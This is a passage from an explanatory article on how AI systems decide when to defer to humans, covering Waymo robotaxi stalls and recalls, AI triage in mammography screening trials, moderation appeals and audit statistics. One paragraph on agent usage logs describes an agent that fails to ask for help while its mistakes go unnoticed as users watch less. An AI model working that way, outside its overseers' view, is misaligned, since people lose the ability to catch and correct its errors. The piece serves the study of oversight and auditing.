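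The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, based on Waymo's data, and just over 800 cars that entered it. Many cars must therefore have stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. City staff who called Waymo's hotline for first responders also had to wait, in one case for 53 minutes.

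Waymo (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars worldwide at any time in February 2026. That could be enough on a normal day. How often the cars request help is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed this figure, so the rates below are invented.

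Suppose each car drives for two hours between requests and each request takes one minute. The fleet then makes about 25 requests a minute and keeps 25 assistants busy on average. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, the number of busy assistants typically differs from that average by about five, the square root of 25. Forty assistants would nearly always be enough, and 70 would leave a wide margin.

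Now suppose a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask after every five minutes of driving. To serve everyone immediately, the company would need about 152 assistants. It has 70, so a queue forms. The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests, and the average wait $W$ in minutes settles where requests match capacity:

$$\frac{800}{5+1+W}+\frac{2200}{120+1+W}=70\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W\approx 9$$

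Each car in the affected area would wait about nine minutes for every five it drives. Cars elsewhere would wait just as long if assistants took requests in order.

The margin disappears because the power cut causes many cars to request help at the same time. Adding cars and assistants in proportion wouldn't help if the power cut affected the same share of the fleet. Covering the worst hour would take 152 assistants, and 127 of them would be idle on a normal day. Alternatively, the 70 assistants could barely keep up if cars in the affected area requested help only once every 15 minutes of driving.

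Waymo chose the second approach. It had set up the confirmation checks when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One judgment about the whole area can then replace hundreds of separate checks, but if it is wrong, every car may act on it. The change gives up more benefit if assistants had often corrected the cars. If the cars were already right at almost every junction, most of the checks gained nothing and some left a car blocking a lane.

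A deferral rule also needs a safe action for the time before anyone answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society writes that he doesn't know what Waymo's system does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition", he would class it as level 4, meaning that it needs no human driver within its operating conditions. He wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition because cars have stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

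### Cars that drove into closed lanes

Waymo's cars had a different problem with roadworks in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing says the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

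These events may have been failures to request help, since a car has no reason to request it for a closure it doesn't recognize. But the filing doesn't record whether any car requested help, and a car that detected the cones but prioritized another hazard made a different mistake. Part of the remedy was to allow more remote assistance after a car had entered a construction zone, which would limit the harm from a missed closure but wouldn't make the car more likely to notice it.

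Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on June 25, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. California then barred the cars from its freeways, citing the repeated entries into construction zones and a car that seemed to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). It isn't clear whether the cars asked for help in these incidents either.

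The seven cars on May 18 ran the same system, so a closure that one car handled wrongly could cause the same error in the next. This shared weakness may have led several cars to continue without asking a human, whereas the earlier power cut had made hundreds ask at the same time. A monitor that tracks only the number of requests could detect the surge during the power cut but not the cars' failure to ask on May 18.

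### Alarms, recalibration and wider margins

The simplest way to detect a change is to track how many cases the system defers, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. With the old scanner, the number of deferrals per 1,000 cases would typically differ from 200 by about 13, so a fall to 100 would clearly indicate a change. But if a new scanner made the AI overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, the system could still defer 200 cases while missing more errors.

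Checking a random sample of the kept cases is more reliable. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would find about seven or eight errors with the old scanner and 22 with the new one. The check takes reviewers' time, and in some services the right answer isn't known until months later, if ever.

Another option is a detector that flags unfamiliar cases one at a time. Danesh and colleagues tested one on YRC-Bench, Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around the familiar situations and asks for help outside it. Methods based on the novice's confidence did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. A detector of unfamiliar cases may ask for help with easy ones and miss hard ones that look familiar. Deep SVDD is only one kind of detector, so others might do better.

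Once an alarm sounds, developers can recalibrate the model on new cases with known answers. This can correct overconfidence and return the number of deferrals to a sensible level. But most recalibration hardly changes the order of the scores, so it can't fix a ranking that the shift has made worse.

They can also widen the margin by deferring more. In the scanner example, the system would have to defer at least 144 more cases to get the error rate on the kept cases back to 7.5%, even if every extra deferral caught an error. If only half did, as with the first 100 deferrals, it would have to defer 312 more. Reviewers would then handle 412 cases per 1,000, about twice as many as before the change. A hospital could probably arrange that over several months, but a service facing a sudden shift would be sending its reviewers more cases just when they were busiest.

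On the glioma patients' scans, only a margin large enough to defer every case would have met even a 20% error limit. Waymo faced a similar situation in November, when it had no remedy for the closed-lane incidents and stopped driving on freeways altogether.

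## How do deferral rules perform in real services?

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where several European programmes have used AI to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets. In the largest studies, people still read every scan, so the results show how well AI can direct radiologists' effort but not what happens when the AI decides a case and nobody checks.

### One reader or two

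Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need only one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule. An AI system called Transpara scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. Scans scoring up to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 (7.2% of the total) went to two. The radiologists saw the score while reading, and for scores of 8 or more they could then turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas.

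The last row of the table comes from the trial's main result, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
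|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, but it did not show that they fell, because the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates includes 1.

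Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, going by the reported rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Early detection may still help those women, and Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

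MASAI tested triage of human effort rather than full deferral. The AI chose which scans warranted a second reading but never decided a case, so its coverage was zero. As long as a person reads every scan, no such rule can cut readings by much more than half, so the 44% reduction is close to the limit.

Withdrawing a second reader can't by itself increase cancer detection, so the increase probably came from the scores and marks, which are a form of advice. Hernström and colleagues had hoped that knowing how common cancer was among the scans in front of them would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low scores and miss fewer cancers on high ones. The radiologists also used their own judgment. The instructions were to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of these women.

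We can't calculate from this trial what share of the ideal benefit was realized, because nobody ran the AI on the control group's scans, and nobody knows what a second radiologist would have said about the scans in the AI group that only one person read.

### Clearing scans with no reader

PRAIM, a German study, comes closer because the AI scored every scan and two radiologists also read each one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software used the two-threshold approach that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. It tagged the least suspicious scans "normal", and for the most suspicious ones it showed an alert, called the *safety net*, if a radiologist was about to call the scan clear.

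Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks on their adjustment, but a randomized trial like MASAI doesn't need this kind of correction.

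The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count them all as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, but another radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some.

The AI tagged 262,055 scans (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. Clearing those scans unread would have missed 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers that screening found. If the baseline is to clear every scan unread and the ideal is to send a radiologist every cancer that screening can find, the AI's rule realized 98.4% of the ideal benefit, but it had to refer almost 200,000 scans.

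Reading the normal-tagged scans also did some harm. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose scans had been tagged normal, and 3,022 of them turned out not to have cancer. That is 67 false alarms for each cancer found. Whether a person should read these scans depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against false alarms and radiologists' time.

The study measured average reading times only in the AI viewer, where radiologists spent 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Based on those averages, with two readers per scan, finding one cancer took an estimated 126 hours of reading among the normal-tagged scans and under three hours among the rest. If radiologists skipped the normal-tagged scans, they would do 57% fewer readings but save only about 43% of reading time, because they already read those scans quickly.

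Eisemann and colleagues modelled this option and found that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans in the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. The gain in detection comes from the safety net and the reading of the remaining scans, and automated clearing keeps both.

The 45 cancers found in normal-tagged scans may understate how many radiologists could find. Those using the AI viewer found 20 among 154,891 such scans, or 1.3 per 10,000, while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers across all the normal-tagged scans. The difference between the two rates is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists' choice of viewer may have contributed to it. But it is what one would expect if a "normal" tag made people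 look less carefully.

Other researchers have simulated AI-only clearing on past scans. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* used 2,652 exams, a quarter of them with cancer. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which radiologists would read only the scans that the AI rated high-risk.

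| Simulation | Human readings saved | Share of detected cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Early study, scores of 1–2 cleared | 17% | 1% |
| Early study, scores of 1–5 cleared | 47% | 7% |
| PRAIM, normal-tagged scans cleared | 57% | 1.6% |
| Norway | about 70% | 2.7% |

The datasets differ too much to rank the AI systems. Savings also depend on the chosen threshold, so the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* does not average them across studies.

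The last column counts only cancers that people found, which makes AI-only clearing look safer than it may be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared how two versions of a commercial model scored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI therefore doesn't give its top score to many of the cancers that radiologists miss. It could help catch some of the others, since it gave its top score to scans that radiologists had cleared.

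CoDoC, which learns from clinicians' past readings, could be tested retrospectively only because clinicians had read every scan. If CoDoC were in use, clinicians would no longer read scans with scores at which the AI decides. The service could then no longer tell whether clinicians would now do better than the AI on those scans.

### Many workflows, one set of scans

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. The AI ran during routine screening, but the two people who read each scan didn't see its output. If the AI flagged a woman for recall after both readers had cleared her, her case went to a further human review. The study then calculated what 17 rules would have done.

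That happened 1,345 times. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found. The reviewers found one extra cancer for about every 122 reviews, most of which took under 30 seconds. For four of the 11, a human arbiter or panel had already considered the case after routine reading and decided not to recall the woman.

The table shows four of the rules. "Readings" assumes that one person does each arbitration.

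| Rule | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything, then review what only the AI flagged | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI replaces the second reader only when both see nothing | Same | −12.2% | −37% |
| The same, plus review of what only the AI flagged | 11 more | −0.8% | −31% |

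GEMINI gives a rough estimate of the share of the ideal benefit realized. Routine double reading, the baseline, found 106 cancers, and the ideal is to find all 117 known cancers, a gain of 11. The rule in the last row realized the whole gain, but only by construction, because those 11 are the cancers its own reviews found. Three other combinations found only 9 or 10 of the 11 (82% to 91%), but they cut recalls by 2.9% to 5.6% and readings by 33% to 36%. Because the ideal gain is only 11 cancers, finding one more or one fewer changes the share by 9 percentage points.

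Only the extra review in the first row happened live. The other rows assume that people would read scans just as well if the AI had replaced their colleague. Nobody yet knows how many women in the study developed interval cancers. The AI also could not read roughly a tenth of the scans sent to it, so the gains across a whole screening programme would be smaller. De Vries and colleagues cite a 33.5% fall in readings, a 20.5% fall in recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women in the Danish capital region, where AI is already in routine use.

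### Thresholds in new clinics

GEMINI also had a mild version of the threshold problem that arises when cases change. The AI's supplier recommended recalibration before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the clinic used thresholds from its older scans. The AI then flagged 14.6% of scans for recall, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. One possible reason for the increase is a software update to the mammography machines.

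Google's mammography AI had a similar problem. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it caught 54.1% of cancers when tested on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both percentages are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that nobody saw at the time. When they then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the thresholds had to be recalibrated.

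A much larger British trial, EDITH, is now under way. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), its entry in a trial registry, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arms:

- Two people read each scan, as now.
- One person reads it, and the AI takes the place of the second reader.
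- The AI scores it first, and one or two people read it depending on the score. Scans with very high scores always go to arbitration.

At least one person will read every scan in all three arms, so EDITH won't test letting AI clear scans alone either, but it is large enough to show modest differences between the rules. Towards the end, the researchers will run several companies' systems on the same past mammograms, which would show how much their errors overlap. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch in November 2026. The main analysis is due at the end of the four-year trial, and results on interval cancers will take longer.

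Some researchers are instead trying to tell radiologists when to ignore the AI. At the RSNA radiology conference, which ended on December 3, 2026, a team including Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented a system with three zones: a reliable positive, a reliable negative, and an uncertain zone where radiologists should rely on their own reading. In an interview with Bahl, Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, gives average sensitivity as 95% with the zones, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% with no AI. (The article's own summary has 93%.)

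The test cases were very unlike those in a screening clinic. Without AI, only 66.4% of the scans that readers called clear were actually clear, compared with more than 99% in screening, so the sample must have contained many cancers. Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, did not differ significantly either. The zones may have made readers more likely to call a scan suspicious without making them better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Bahl calls for larger studies.

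### Appeals and interruptions

Outside medicine, services usually learn about errors only when someone complains. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their automated moderation and how many decisions they reverse after complaints. The number of reversals is a poor measure of how often the system should have deferred to a human, because users choose which decisions to appeal.

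Suppose a model removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones. The platform receives 380 appeals and, if its reviewers make no mistakes, reverses 200 removals. Those reversals are 53% of appeals and 2% of all removals, while the model's true error rate is 10% of removals. If the platform makes the appeal button easier to find and both kinds of appeal double, reversals also double, although the model is no worse.

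Appeals miss some kinds of errors more than others. People who don't know the rules, or who write in a language that the appeal form doesn't support, may rarely appeal. An author has no reason to appeal when the model wrongly leaves a post up, so those errors surface only if somebody else reports them. Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that the system should have deferred, because the user may have explained context that a reviewer would not have known from the post alone.

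Usage logs from AI agents have a similar weakness. Developers can count how often an agent stops to ask a question and how often a user interrupts it, but users don't interrupt every time the agent fails to ask when it should. Suppose that an agent ought to ask on 100 occasions. It asks on 50 of them, and users interrupt it on another 20. The agent stops itself 2.5 times as often as users stop it, but neither count includes the 30 occasions when it should have asked and no one stepped in.

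Suppose users then come to trust the agent, watch it less closely, and step in only 5 times. The ratio rises to 10, which looks like better judgment by the agent, but its behaviour is unchanged and 45 mistakes go unnoticed instead of 30. Interruptions can also overstate the problem, since people interrupt for other reasons, such as changing their minds.

### What a service would have to record

To calculate its share of the ideal benefit, a service needs three kinds of record that most don't keep:

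- *The model's answer on deferred cases.* This usually costs little to store.
- *A reviewer's answer on a random sample of kept cases.* This is the only direct evidence of cases that the system should have deferred but didn't.
- *What turned out to be true.* In screening, this means cancer diagnoses over the following years.

Suppose the system from the 1,000-case example handles 100,000 cases a year, keeping 80,000 and deferring 20,000. From its records on the deferred cases, the service knows that reviewers corrected 7,000 of the AI's errors and introduced 3,000 new ones, for a net gain of 4,000 right answers. It doesn't know the number of missed deferrals, which are kept cases where the AI was wrong and a reviewer would have been right.

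It therefore sends a random 2% of the kept cases, 1,600 in all, to reviewers who don't know which cases are part of the audit. This adds 8% to their workload. If $k$ is the number of missed deferrals in the sample and $f$ the fraction sampled, the estimated total and its standard error are

$$\hat M=\frac{k}{f},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{k}}{f}$$

With $k=60$ and $f=0.02$, the estimate is 3,000 missed deferrals, with a 95% interval from about 2,240 to 3,760. The hindsight oracle would have gained the 7,000 corrections plus the missed deferrals, so

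$$\text{share of the ideal benefit}=\frac{4{,}000}{7{,}000+\hat M}=\frac{4{,}000}{10{,}000}=40\%$$

The interval for the share runs from 37% to 43%. A small audit is enough to measure this system well.

An audit needs the true answers as much as it needs a good sample. In this audit, reviewers would disagree with the AI on about 300 of the 1,600 cases but would be right on only 60 of those. An auditor who counted every disagreement as an AI error would estimate 15,000 missed deferrals, five times the correct number, and might conclude that the system should defer far more. The service needs to establish the true answers only for the 300 disputed cases, since deferring can't improve the result when the reviewer and the AI agree.

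A 2% audit works much less well when errors are rare. Suppose Vara's software had cleared PRAIM's 262,055 normal-tagged scans by itself, and radiologists had then read a random 2%, or 5,241 scans. On average, they would find 0.9 of the 45 cancers among the cleared scans. They would have about a 40% chance of finding none, in which case they could not rule out a total as high as 150. To estimate the total to within about 50%, they would have to read more than a third of the scans, which would undo much of the reduction in their workload.

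Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps a little. If the tenth of scans closest to the threshold contained two-thirds of the missed cancers, the best division of the same 5,241 readings would lower the standard error from about 47 cancers to 38, which is still nearly as large as the number being estimated.

Later outcomes are more informative for rare errors, because a cancer registry covers every woman, not just those in the sample. But a later diagnosis doesn't show that a radiologist would have seen anything on the original scan. To test this, a screening service could give radiologists the cleared scans of women who later developed cancer, mixed with enough scans of healthy women to prevent guessing. The number of cancers the radiologists found would estimate the missed deferrals, and their false alarms would indicate how many healthy women they would also have flagged if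 those scans had been deferred to them.
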